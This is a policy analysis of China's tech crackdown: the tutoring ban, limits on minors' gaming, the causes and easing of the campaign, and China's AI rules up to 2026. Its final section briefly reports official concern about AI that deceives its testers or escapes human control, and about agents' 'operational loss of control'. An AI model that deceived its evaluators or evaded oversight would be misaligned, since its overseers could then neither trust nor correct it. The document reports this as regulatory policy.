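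Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Biting the hand that teaches*, used online job advertisements and company registrations to measure the tutoring ban's effect on employment. Within four months, tutoring companies advertised 89% fewer jobs, half as many new companies opened as before, and three times as many closed. The economists put the total at 3 million "job losses", but their own summary, *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, calls the same 3 million job openings. Advertisements show vacancies rather than dismissals, so the number of people who lost their jobs could be higher or lower.

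Arts and sports schools suffered too, although the government wanted children to attend them. Huang and colleagues say this was partly because many entrepreneurs ran both these and academic tutoring schools, and could not keep one kind going without the other. They estimate that the state lost at least 11 billion yuan of value-added tax in 18 months. That is a very small share of the roughly 6 trillion yuan that the tax raises each year.

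### Did families spend less on tutoring?

The best evidence on families is a Peking University survey of tens of thousands of households, conducted in several rounds. Wei Yi used it in *减负政策的短期效果评估* (2024) to compare tutoring in school subjects before and after the double reduction. The spending figures are averages over all primary and secondary pupils, including those without a tutor.

| Date of survey | Pupils with a tutor | Average spending a year |
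|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38.0% | 2,256 yuan |
| 2019 | 24.3% | 2,022 yuan |
| July–September 2021 | 24.3% | 2,454 yuan |
| June–September 2022 | 17.4% | 1,508 yuan |
| 2023 | 13.7% | 1,625 yuan |

(The families in the third row were describing the school year before the policy.)

More than half of the fall in participation came before the double reduction, between 2017 and 2019, when officials ran an earlier campaign against tutoring companies. After adjusting for differences between families, Wei estimates that the double reduction lowered participation by another six to eight percentage points. The pandemic may account for some of that drop, because many cities were under lockdown in 2022. But participation fell again in 2023, as the lockdowns ended.

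The government reduced the number of families paying for tutoring, but those who still paid spent more. Dividing average spending by the share of pupils with a tutor gives about 5,900 yuan per tutored pupil in 2017, 10,100 in 2021 and 11,900 in 2023.

Liu and colleagues were much more critical of the policy. In late 2023 they surveyed 10,120 mothers online and asked about each year since 2019. They measured how strictly each city enforced the policy by counting official documents and news articles that mentioned undercover visits, blacklists, inspections, violations or the public naming of offenders. In stricter cities, participation in tutoring was 2 to 6.6 percentage points higher than in the most lenient ones, and spending was 18% to 62% higher. Most of the increase was in individual tutoring, which inspectors find hard to detect. Liu and colleagues think stricter enforcement made parents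 more anxious, which led them to look for private tutors.

This doesn't show that tutoring increased in China as a whole. Liu and colleagues compare strict cities with lenient ones and remove any change that all cities shared. They would get the same result if the policy reduced tutoring everywhere, but by less in the strict cities. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a city with a growing illegal market gives officials more violations to report. Strict and lenient cities followed similar trends in 2019 and 2020, but illegal tutoring could still have grown faster in some cities after the ban. Wei's survey is the better guide to the national trend because families were interviewed both before and after the policy and didn't have to remember what they had spent four years earlier.

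Both studies suggest that the richest families kept their tutors. Wei found a clear reduction in tutoring only among families between the 60th and 80th percentiles of income, and no significant change among the richest fifth. Liu and colleagues found that children from the poorest quarter of families fell in their class rankings, apparently because schools set less homework and their parents couldn't pay for tutoring to make up for it. The government had hoped to make education more equal but may have made it less equal.

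### The underground market

Parents had good reason to break the rules, because the policy made tutoring harder to buy while their children still had to compete with classmates in the same entrance examinations. Bloomberg's *China's $100 Billion Tutoring Ban Backfires, Spawning Black Market* (2023) reported that many middle-class families were under more financial strain than before. Wei cites a survey of 3,633 parents by Liu Junyan, an education researcher who found that some of the demand had gone underground and that prices had risen.

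Nearly 90% of the parents in a 2022 survey would not give up tutoring in school subjects, according to Caixin's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024). This is hard to reconcile with Wei's finding that about 17% of pupils had a tutor that year, unless the survey mainly covered families who were already paying for one. Wei's figures may also be too low, since some parents would hesitate to tell an interviewer about an illegal tutor.

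The government's evidence of success leaves out the underground market. The ministry announced that spending on tutoring in school subjects had fallen by 40% in two years, but China Daily's *Gains made in reducing school stress* specifies that this counted only money "legally spent". In an official survey of 272,000 parents and 236,000 pupils, more than 80% were satisfied with the campaign. Some may well have been glad of lighter homework, but people may also have been reluctant to complain to the government about a policy that Xi approved.

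Some families paid for an educational advantage in other ways. *Priced In or Bet On?*, a 2026 paper on housing in Seoul, cites research by Jia and colleagues, who found that the restrictions on tutoring raised the price of homes near good schools in one Chinese city.

Enforcement also weakened after the first year or two. Liu and colleagues write that some local officials became less vigilant, and that in early 2024 the central government issued another notice demanding vigorous enforcement.

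### Three hours of games a week

The state had been restricting video games since 2000, when it limited the production and sale of consoles. In November 2019 it capped online gaming for under-18s at 90 minutes a day (ten and a half hours in an ordinary week), or three hours on public holidays, and banned it between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m.

In August 2021 the National Press and Publication Administration, which regulates games, cut minors' online gaming to three hours in most weeks. They could play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, according to Xinhua's *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021). DW's *China pulls the plug on under-18 gamers* (2021) reports that officials worried about eyesight as well as addiction. Earlier that month a state newspaper had called games "spiritual opium", and Tencent, the largest games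 company in China, lost about a tenth of its value within hours.

Companies enforce the limit by checking identities. The regulator's notice requires every online game to connect to a national real-name verification system and every player to register with valid identity details, typically a name and national identity number. The system checks whether the two match, and the company blocks anyone under 18 outside the permitted hours. Companies may not serve players who refuse to register.

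Minors can get around this by using a parent's or grandparent's account, so Tencent asks for a face scan when some adult accounts are used for gaming for a long time at night, and treats anyone who refuses as a minor. Tencent can afford such checks more easily than the thousands of small studios under the same rule.

### The freeze on new games

The regulator hurt the gaming industry more by withholding licences. No company can legally sell a game in China without one, and after July 2021 the regulator approved no new games for almost nine months. It gave no public explanation. A similar freeze had occurred in 2018.

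Approvals resumed on 11 April 2022 with a list of 45 games, none of them from Tencent or its main rival, NetEase. Tencent did not get a licence for a major commercial game until November, and approvals of foreign games resumed in late December. Revenue in the Chinese games market fell by about 10% in 2022, to 266 billion yuan.

The freeze did more commercial damage than the time limit because children spend little on games. Minors accounted for only 4.8% of Tencent's receipts from games in China in September 2020, so the company could lose nearly all of them without much harm. A tutoring company that taught only schoolchildren had no adult customers to make up for such a loss.

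### Did children play less?

The largest independent study covers the 2019 limits. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023, Nature Human Behaviour) uses records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records cover 7 billion hours of play in China, from 11 weeks before the limits took effect to 11 weeks after. They come from more than a million games and 2.4 billion player profiles. Some people must have several profiles, since there are more profiles than people in China.

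The researchers counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days of the week. On average, 0.77% of profiles played heavily in a given week before the limits and 0.88% afterwards, so the odds of heavy play rose by a factor of 1.14. Before seeing the data, the researchers had decided to disregard any change smaller than a factor of two, so they don't claim that the limits backfired. Heavy play increased more over the same weeks in several other countries, including Belgium and Poland.

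They also followed 10,000 profiles that had played in every week of the study, including players who might have used a virtual private network to appear to be abroad. These players became slightly more likely to play heavily after the limits took effect. They also analysed the weeks around September 2021 and found no reduction after the one-hour rule either. Average play per profile rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week.

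But the records don't include players' ages, so it's very hard to tell whether the limits worked. Tencent reported that minors made up 6.4% of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If the share was similar in Unity's data and every minor had stopped playing, total playing time would have fallen by about 6.4%. A 7% rise among adults would have completely offset this, and average playing time did rise by 7% in the study. A change in children's play would be even less likely to halve the number of heavy players, the kind of reduction the researchers had decided to treat as meaningful.

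Unity's customers also include many small developers, and children may have moved to those developers' games because Tencent's games enforced the limits. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge these problems but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their study is good evidence that the limits did not reduce heavy gaming in general, at least in games made with Unity, but weak evidence about children.

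The industry's figures suggest a large effect. Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% in September 2021, the first month of the one-hour rule. In November 2022 an industry committee found that over 75% of minors were playing for less than three hours a week, and it declared gaming addiction among them "basically solved". Tencent and the committee both had an interest in pleasing the regulator, and Tencent's figures count a child who uses an adult's account as an adult. Still, the fall is so large that the rules probably reduced children's play on the biggest games. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much of their play moved to borrowed accounts and smaller games.

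### The draft rules of December 2023

On 22 December 2023 the regulator published draft rules that would have affected players of all ages. The rules would have required companies to set spending limits and stop rewarding players for logging in daily, buying something for the first time, or making several purchases in a row. Many mobile games depend on such rewards for their income.

Tencent's shares fell by 12% that day and NetEase's by 25%. The two companies lost tens of billions of dollars in market value. The regulator quickly promised to study the objections, and three days later it approved 105 new Chinese games, an unusually large number. In early January, Reuters reported that the authorities had removed Feng Shixin, who ran the publishing bureau of the party's propaganda department and oversaw the games regulator. Around 23 January, the day after the public comment period ended,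 the draft disappeared from the regulator's website.

Shareholders' losses alone can't explain the retreat, because New Oriental's shareholders lost a much larger share of their money in July 2021 and the government gave them nothing. The double reduction was a finished policy that the party's top leaders had approved at a meeting chaired by Xi, while the draft on games came from a regulator that was still asking for comments. China's economy was also weaker by the end of 2023.

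### Both industries in 2026

The ban on for-profit tutoring for grades 1 to 9 is still in place, but the large companies have recovered by selling other things. New Oriental moved into livestreamed shopping, study tours and non-academic classes. It took in $4.9 billion in the year to May 2025, more than in the year before the ban. Tutoring for older pupils is still legal. In March 2025, more than 6,000 institutions were teaching senior high-school pupils, over 2,000 of them for profit, according to education ministry figures cited by Liu and colleagues.

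Families now spend more of their education budgets on equipment for studying at home. Chinese companies sold 6.3 million learning tablets in 2025 for almost 20 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets, AI Fuels China's New Edtech Boom* (2026). The Duojing Education Research Institute, whose report Caixin summarises, expects the market for educational devices to reach 69 billion yuan in 2026, up from 25 billion in 2020. It found that total family spending on education had not fallen. In 2023 the richest quarter of households spent six times as much on tutoring in school subjects as the poorest quarter.

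The games industry has recovered more fully. The regulator approved about 500 games in 2022, over 1,000 in 2023 and over 1,400 in 2024. When the Chinese game *Black Myth: Wukong* became an international hit in August 2024, state media celebrated it as a cultural export. The market brought in about 350 billion yuan in 2025, roughly a third more than in 2022. Beijing has kept the one-hour rule for minors, who were never a large part of the market.

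## Why did the 2020–2022 crackdown begin, and why did it ease?

The crackdown eased mainly because China's economy was in trouble by spring 2022. The reasons it began are less clear. Officials justified each measure separately, and their one phrase for the whole campaign, the "disorderly expansion of capital", was vague and appeared only after the campaign had started. Some researchers blame a bureaucracy that does too little for years and then too much. Others think that the leaders felt strong enough to withstand the effects of a crackdown, that they wanted money and engineers to move from consumer apps to chips and factories, or that Xi disliked what the companies were doing to society and to the Party's authority. Each explanation could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about AI.

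### Too little regulation, then too much

The law professor Angela Zhang gives the most detailed account of how the crackdown unfolded. She published an early version in *Agility Over Stability* (2022) and developed it in her book *High Wire* (2024) as the "dynamic pyramid" model. The pyramid's four levels are the top leaders, the regulators, the companies, and the public, including the merchants and delivery workers who depend on internet platforms. Zhang describes the system as hierarchical, because regulators answer to the leaders above them, not to voters or courts. She also calls it volatile, because enforcement swings between very lax and very harsh, and fragile, because harsh measures do so much unintended damage, especially to investors' confidence, that the results don't last.

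The cycle starts when the leaders back an industry. In 2015 they adopted Internet Plus, a programme first proposed by Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, to bring the internet into traditional industries. Zhang told The Wire China that regulators were then lenient with internet companies, because strict action might have seemed to contradict the leaders' wishes. The companies lobbied hard, and censorship muted complaints from the public. Officials had little reason to report problems, so the leaders heard about them late.

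By 2020, Ant had become a problem too large to hide. The central bank had worried about private financial companies since scandals at the Anbang and Tomorrow groups, and had been tightening its rules since 2018. Ant dropped "Financial" from its name, presented itself as a technology company and reached a valuation of about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan Chase. Then Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, attacked China's financial regulation in a speech in late October. Officials took the matter to the top leaders, who stopped Ant's stock market listing.

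Other regulators took this as a signal and began campaign-style enforcement, in which a long period of tolerance gives way to sudden, intense action. According to Zhang, agencies went too far because they wanted to show loyalty and to gain powers before rival agencies did, and neither the courts nor the companies held them back. Her example in Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*, is the market regulator's one-sentence notice on Christmas Eve 2020 announcing its investigation of Alibaba. The company's shares fell more than 13% the next trading day, erasing over $100 billion in market value. When the regulator fined Alibaba four months later, the shares rose 7% because investors had feared worse.

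The leaders also hear late about the damage from enforcement, so they let enforcement go on too long and then reverse course abruptly. Alibaba lost more than 75% of its market value before they eased the crackdown, which Zhang dates to about 18 months after the suspension of Ant's listing. Regulators were wary afterwards, and Zhang thinks the fall in games companies' shares in December 2023 made them warier. While regulators are wary, an industry can grow with little supervision until the next crisis.

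Zhang finds the same pattern in China's response to COVID-19. Local officials suppressed early warnings, then the state imposed severe lockdowns and later lifted them almost overnight. The regulation of tutoring also fits the pattern, since three decades of weak rules came before the meeting that Xi chaired in May 2021.

The model is better at explaining why a campaign spreads and overshoots than why the leaders start one. In a review of *High Wire*, Yukyung Yeo leaves the question of what would trigger a similar shift for generative AI to future research. Zhang may also overstate how little the leaders knew. In a DigiChina forum (2023), a Leiden University lecturer pointed out that legislators began drafting China's data laws in 2018 and that the State Council published an agenda for regulating platforms in 2019. The collapse of peer-to-peer lending had also cost investors, many of them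 ordinary people, 800 billion yuan and made regulators nervous about other online finance. The lecturer conceded that the campaign's intensity was hard to foresee.

### Technological confidence and economic growth

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argue that China's leaders tighten control over technology when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel vulnerable. They divide the years since 2017 into four eras.

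| Era | Economic growth | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | about 6.5% a year | catching up | minimal |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | largely caught up | strict |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | behind, after ChatGPT | looser |
| Crossroads, since early 2025 | weak | strong again, after DeepSeek-R1 | uncertain |

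In the Crackdown Era, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in key areas of AI, so strict rules seemed to carry little risk. ChatGPT then showed that Chinese companies had fallen behind, just as growth slumped and the United States restricted chip sales. In June 2023 youth unemployment reached 21.3%. The planning ministry, the NDRC, gained influence over AI policy while the CAC lost it, and the government softened its draft rules on generative AI.

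Singer and Sheehan argue that the leaders' confidence and economic growth had risen and fallen together until early 2025, which made policy fairly predictable. DeepSeek's success then broke the pattern, they say, by restoring the leaders' confidence while the economy was still weak. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of that year. Confidence now gave the leaders a reason to tighten control, while the weak economy gave them a reason to loosen it.

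Their own figures don't quite support this. The two factors had already diverged in the Go-Go Era, when the economy grew by 6.5% a year but the leaders thought China was behind in AI, and regulation was light. If weakness in either growth or confidence in technology is enough to keep regulation light, the leaders should have stayed lenient in 2025 as well. The 8.4% growth of 2021 was also partly a rebound from the pandemic, and average growth over 2020 and 2021 was about 5.3% a year, lower than in the Go-Go Era. Growth alone therefore can't explain why the leaders tightened control in 2020, and the argument depends heavily on their confidence in technology, which is hard to measure.

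China's leaders began to ease the crackdown in March and April 2022, months before the American chip controls in October and ChatGPT in November. Those events therefore can't explain why the pressure on internet companies began to ease, though they may explain why the rules on generative AI became softer in 2023.

### Moving money and engineers into strategic industries

The crackdown spared many technology companies. In 2021 the state was still investing heavily in chips and AI and supporting Huawei. The economist Noah Smith inferred a motive from this in *Why is China smashing its tech industry?*, published on Noahpinion that summer. He argued that the leaders wanted technology that adds to national power, and that games, shopping apps and food delivery were using up capital and talented engineers. He reasoned that if the state made those businesses risky, investors and graduates would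 go elsewhere. Smith drew on Dan Wang, an analyst of Chinese technology, who had reported Xi's warning in 2020 that China must "never deindustrialize".

Others read the leaders the same way. "Xi doesn't care whether people can have their meals delivered 14% faster," the China scholar Jude Blanchette said in an interview that Fortune (2021) quoted. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Is Beijing Changing Tack on Big Tech?* noted that Xi had repeatedly warned against a drift from the "real" economy to the "virtual" one.

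Investors did move their money. Venture funding in China reached a record $131 billion in 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *China venture funding hits record US$131 billion despite crackdown*, as start-ups turned to chips, robotics and business software. *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) compared 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent and four other large platforms had a strong presence with 127 in which they did not, over the 12 months before and after new antitrust guidelines took effect in February 2021. Investment fell in the industries with a strong platform presence relative to the others, although the guidelines were supposed to open those industries to new competitors. The study left out industries that the state had consistently favoured, such as robotics and new materials, so it can't show where the money went.

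It is also hard to tell how much of the shift the crackdown caused. The Japan Times (2022) dated the shift's real start to 2018, when a US ban on exports to the telecoms company ZTE forced it to shut down large parts of its business. The crackdown then narrowed the range of industries that investors considered safe, and investors competed so heavily for the same deals that they joked about "PPT companies", start-ups with nothing but a PowerPoint presentation. The state has less destructive ways to direct capital, such as its own venture funds. Isabelle Zhang (2025) studied these funds in 280 Chinese cities over 20 years and found that they increased early-stage investment but seemed to discourage entrepreneurship overall, because money flooded into favoured industries and crowded out the rest.

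The redirection account explains why some industries were spared better than it explains why others were targeted. The central bank had its own reasons to stop Ant, and few of the tutors who lost their jobs were likely to become chip engineers. The crackdown also hurt some of the companies best placed to strengthen China against the United States. Alibaba and Tencent lost most of their market value while American technology companies grew rapidly. Angela Zhang at first expected the redirection to make China more competitive, but she came to think that it had widened the gap with the United States. Foreign venture investment in Chinese companies fell from $67 billion in 2021 to $19 billion in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *China’s govt push boosts VC investments in AI and semiconductors*, though tension with the United States contributed to the fall.

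### Inequality, children and the Party's authority

The crackdowns on tutoring and games are easier to explain by the kind of society Xi and the Party wanted. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interviewer asked Zhang about a passage in her book that links many seemingly random policies since 2020 to a desire to reduce inequality. Xi's slogan for reducing inequality was "common prosperity". Expensive tutoring gave richer children an advantage and made it costlier to raise a child while births were falling. On 31 May 2021, ten days after the meeting on tutoring, the Politburo raised the limit on children per couple from two to three and promised to reduce what families spend on education.

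Officials also objected to youth culture. An Asia Society fellow in the DigiChina forum argued that the measures against tutoring, games and effeminate male celebrities had more to do with Xi's ideology than with technology, and should not be grouped with rules on algorithms. In August 2021, state media republished a commentary by a known Maoist that called for a "profound transformation" of the country. Smith thought the commentary confirmed his theory about national power, but it fits the ideological explanation at least as well.

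The leaders were also concerned about private wealth. In The Cognitive Revolution's *China's Tech Tightrope*, Zhang says the last thing they wanted was for one entrepreneur to gain so much wealth and influence through the country's largest financial company. The leaders got much of what they wanted. Ma gave up control of Ant, which had to sell half of its lending business to state companies. State bodies also bought "golden shares" in several media platforms. These tiny stakes can come with a board seat and a veto over some decisions.

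A wish to punish Jack Ma can't explain the whole campaign. The Leiden lecturer asked why Tencent and Didi suffered if he was the target, and Smith noted that Tencent's Pony Ma, who had courted the leaders, had lost even more money than Jack Ma by then. The broader ideological account can explain why those companies suffered, but it doesn't easily explain the easing, since births were still falling in 2022 and the Party had not given up common prosperity. It does help explain why the government kept the tutoring ban and the one-hour limit on children's gaming, even as it lifted most of the pressure on shopping and ride-hailing companies.

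### How the crackdown ended

China's leaders signalled the end of the crackdown in stages. On 16 March 2022 a State Council committee on financial stability promised more transparent rules for platforms, and on 29 April the Politburo called on officials to finish the "special rectification" and move to normal supervision, according to China Briefing's *China Eases its Crackdown on the Technology Sector*. On 17 May Liu He, the vice-premier in charge of the economy, said he supported technology companies listing their shares at home and abroad.

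China's leaders had clear economic reasons to ease the crackdown. Lincoln Daily News' *China signals easing of tech squeeze in bid to lift economy* reported that lockdowns had closed businesses and disrupted supply chains, and that private economists doubted China would reach its 5.5% growth target. The April Politburo meeting also discussed the effects of the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, growth in new hiring at the top internet companies was down 50% from a year earlier. American regulators were threatening to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges, and the leaders wanted stability before a Party congress in the autumn.

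The economy looks like a stronger reason for the easing than the crackdown's success. One contributor to ChinaFile thought the crackdown would have ended anyway, because it had corrected many of the anticompetitive practices it targeted, and the Politburo's talk of completing the work fits this view. But the government announced the easing before it had finished with the most prominent companies. The CAC fined Didi in July, and the head of the banking regulator did not call the clean-up of the platforms' financial businesses "basically complete" until January 2023. If the government had simply been finishing a job, it would probably have settled those cases first.

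Xi gave the clearest sign of reconciliation on 17 February 2025, when he met private business leaders in Beijing. It was the first such meeting since November 2018, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Xi’s Messages From Private Enterprise Symposium* (2025). He told them it was a "prime time" for private enterprise. Jack Ma attended, and Bloomberg's *Xi hosts summit with Jack Ma, Chinese private sector leaders* (2025) described the event as a signal of support after years of turmoil.

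CGTN's *President Xi meets private entrepreneurs, injecting confidence into private sector* (2025) named speakers from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming company New Hope, Will Semiconductor, Unitree Robotics and the electronics maker Xiaomi. None of them runs mainly an internet business. Zhang concluded that Xi still wanted AI, robots, electric cars and clean energy above all, and tolerated shopping and games companies because they provide jobs. The 2025 guest list is good evidence that the redirection account describes Xi's priorities, but weaker evidence of his motives in 2020.

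Regulation of the platforms continued after that. In October 2025 the authorities began to enforce a list of 49 forbidden practices in online hotel booking and restaurant services, including price controls and violations of consumers' rights. Caixin Global's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) describes this as a test for a wider campaign against ruinous competition. This time officials published the list of forbidden practices and started with two industries.

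### What to expect for a strategic industry

If the redirection account is right, an industry that the state calls strategic should receive money and protection, and officials should step in mainly when companies waste resources or let technology leave the country. But AI hasn't always clearly had that label. Wang (2023), in *China notes, July ’23*, suspected that the leaders saw language models as something like social media, which would explain why they were slow to let the public use them. DeepSeek's success and the AI Plus programme have since made it much less likely that the leaders see the models this way.

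Under Zhang's model, regulators should be lenient toward a strategic technology for a long time, because they won't want to obstruct something the leaders support. She predicted in 2024 that they would do too little about large AI companies, and in Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, recorded in 2026, she still describes regulation of generative AI as light. But she has also warned that lax rules now could lead to a crisis later. Regulators would then tighten the rules late and abruptly, after an accident or a public embarrassment, and might loosen them once they began to hurt the economy.

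Under Singer and Sheehan's cycle, Beijing would tighten control if its leaders came to think that Chinese AI was secure at the frontier and the economy recovered. It would loosen control if the American lead widened or the slump deepened. But tighter control need not mean slower development, and some recent controls are ones that a government trying to win a race could impose. In 2025, officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees surrendered their passports because they might know state secrets. Beijing has since forced the reversal of Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus.

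If ideology was the main cause of the crackdown, AI's strategic status offers companies the least protection. The state might favour AI as a tool for industry and science and still act harshly against chatbots that it blames for harming children, or against a founder who becomes too powerful. Companies could face severe limits on some products while their most advanced research continued, unless the leaders saw that research as a threat to the Party's authority.

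## How far does China's regulation of AI restrain frontier development?

China's binding AI rules mostly cover what companies offer to the public. A company needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China before it opens a chatbot to Chinese users, and the regulator looks hardest at how the chatbot answers political questions. The same company can train a more powerful model and use it internally with few restrictions. Since 2024, Chinese officials and their advisers have written much about AI that deceives its testers or escapes human control, but nearly all of it is guidance or still in draft. The state also decides where leading researchers may travel and who may buy AI companies, but these controls protect Chinese AI development more than they restrain it.

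### What a company must do before and after release

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API.

A company must get its training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and get people's consent to use their personal information unless the law provides another basis. If it employs people to label data, it must give them clear rules, train them and check samples of their work.

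Before launch, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. That description probably covers any general chatbot. China created the algorithm registry in March 2022, when it began to regulate the recommendation systems that choose what people see in apps. According to the Carnegie Endowment, running the registry taught CAC officials what information was useful and what they could realistically demand. Specialised CAC teams also audit the models, mainly to check that they respond acceptably to politically sensitive questions. TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, has written detailed technical requirements, which are burdensome but make it clearer to developers how to comply.

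After launch, the company must label images and video as AI-generated, handle complaints and try to keep minors from becoming addicted. If its model produces illegal content, the company has to stop it, correct the model through further training and report the incident. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm.

The rules hold the company legally responsible as the producer of the content. When Zhipu applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that it had to comply with at least half a dozen AI regulations and act as a gatekeeper against illegal information. It said it couldn't be sure of always satisfying regulators. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) quotes the filing as saying that a failure "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences". Lawyers put even remote risks into such documents, so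 the warning doesn't show that the rules have hindered Zhipu much. The most serious penalty in the Interim Measures is an order to suspend the service, though other laws provide for fines and criminal charges.

Companies have somewhat better protection against private lawsuits. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges to hold AI companies liable only if they were at fault, unless a specific law provides otherwise. Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) advises that documented safeguards will strengthen a company's defence.

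### Ernie Bot's five-month wait

Baidu demonstrated Ernie Bot in March 2023 but let only invited users try it. The CAC published draft rules for such services on 11 April and final rules in July, which took effect on 15 August. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months after the demonstration.

For most of that time Baidu had no settled procedure to complete, so it was probably waiting more for the rules than for the review. Baidu presumably lost users because the delay kept its product from the public, but the final rules would not have stopped the company from training a better model in the meantime.

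Later applicants seem to have had an easier time. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Because the 2023 rules were in force for only four and a half months of that year, the monthly rate rose less sharply than the annual totals, from about 14 to 20 if all 64 filings came in those months. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials may have become less worried about chatbots because each answer goes to one person. A chatbot that makes a forbidden remark about Tiananmen does much less damage to the Party's control of information than a social media post shared by millions.

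### How the 2023 rules became softer

The CAC's draft of April 2023 was much stricter than the final text. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) compared several of the clauses.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Work not offered to the public | no explicit exemption | exempt |
| Quality of training data | must be true, accurate, objective and diverse | company must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
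| Security assessment | every public service | services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Users | must register their real identities | sign a service agreement |
| Fines | up to 100,000 yuan | no separate fine; penalties under other laws, or suspension |

The change on training data mattered most to developers. A language model learns from a vast amount of text, much of it false or biased, so no company could have guaranteed that all of it was true and objective. The final rule instead requires companies to try to improve the data, which they can do. The Library of Congress also reports that the CAC removed a clause making companies responsible for the legality of their data sources, but the final text still requires lawful sources.

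The draft would also have required all training data to comply with China's information controls, according to a New York Times article in The Star. Many early Chinese models were built on open models such as Meta's Llama, which had been trained on Reddit, Wikipedia and other sites containing material that China censors. The requirement would have set Chinese companies back by months. The final rules instead require a company to make its model's output comply, and only if the public can use the model.

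The exemption for work not offered to the public matters more for frontier AI. It covers companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without providing it to the Chinese public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it in its own research without filing anything under these rules. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) thought the final text was more tolerant of immature services and put more emphasis on innovation.

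The removal of the fine matters much less, because a fine of about $14,000 would have been trivial for Baidu and regulators kept the power to shut down a service.

Chinese scholars pressed for many of these changes at round tables and in published articles that proposed specific amendments, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", an analysis by the law professor Zhang Linghan, made the case for leniency in its title. The NDRC, which wanted growth, was the second agency to sign the final rules, a sign of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. It is hard to say whose pressure mattered most, because the weak economy and the shock of ChatGPT gave officials their own reasons to relax the rules.

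### Labels, companions and agents

Since September 2025, China has required companies to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and hidden data in the file. The labels help people and platforms recognise fakes, but the requirement doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

The CAC and four other agencies went further with human-like chatbots that act as friends or partners. Their draft rules of December 2025 required companies to train these chatbots only on government-approved information and to build emotional profiles of users, so that the companies could step in if someone seemed likely to harm themselves. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the research group Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, compares them with the draft. The agencies limited the rules to services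 that provide continuous emotional interaction, and left out tutoring and office tools. They also dropped a requirement for a human to take over the conversation when a user was suicidal, and the company must instead give assistance and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

In both 2023 and 2026, officials relaxed the clauses that developers would have found hardest to follow, but in 2026 they also made the rules for children stricter. Companies may not provide virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, need parental consent for users under 14, and must offer separate modes for different age groups.

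In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry published a joint policy on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes it as significant because earlier regulation had focused on filing, content and data. The three agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the dangers, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They want developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users to keep the final say over decisions.

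The policy is a set of "implementation opinions". Such documents usually set the direction for ministries and local officials, and affect companies through later rules and standards. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported in July that the authorities had approved a project to write one such standard, a mandatory national standard on agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

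### Still no national AI law

Chinese lawyers have discussed a comprehensive AI law for years, but after ChatGPT appeared, the government put its plans aside and added rules one at a time. Three groups of scholars have since written drafts of their own. The latest draft, from Nanjing University in April 2026, is only 13 pages long and would leave most details to later regulations. The same month, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one because conditions were "not ripe" and the other because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

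By July the government intended to speed up legislation, according to China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). But the Supreme People's Court still assumed in its September guidance that China had no dedicated AI law, as National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026) notes. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no AI law among those the national legislature passed on 6 November, and Greenberg Traurig confirmed on 4 December that China still had none.

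China's legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but the clause gives developers no new binding duties. AI Safety in China treated the addition as a sign of continued attention from policymakers.

### The safety framework, from 2024 to 2026

China's most detailed official discussion of dangerous AI is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The first version already discussed frontier risks at some length, according to AI Safety in China. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found more concern in the second version about misuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

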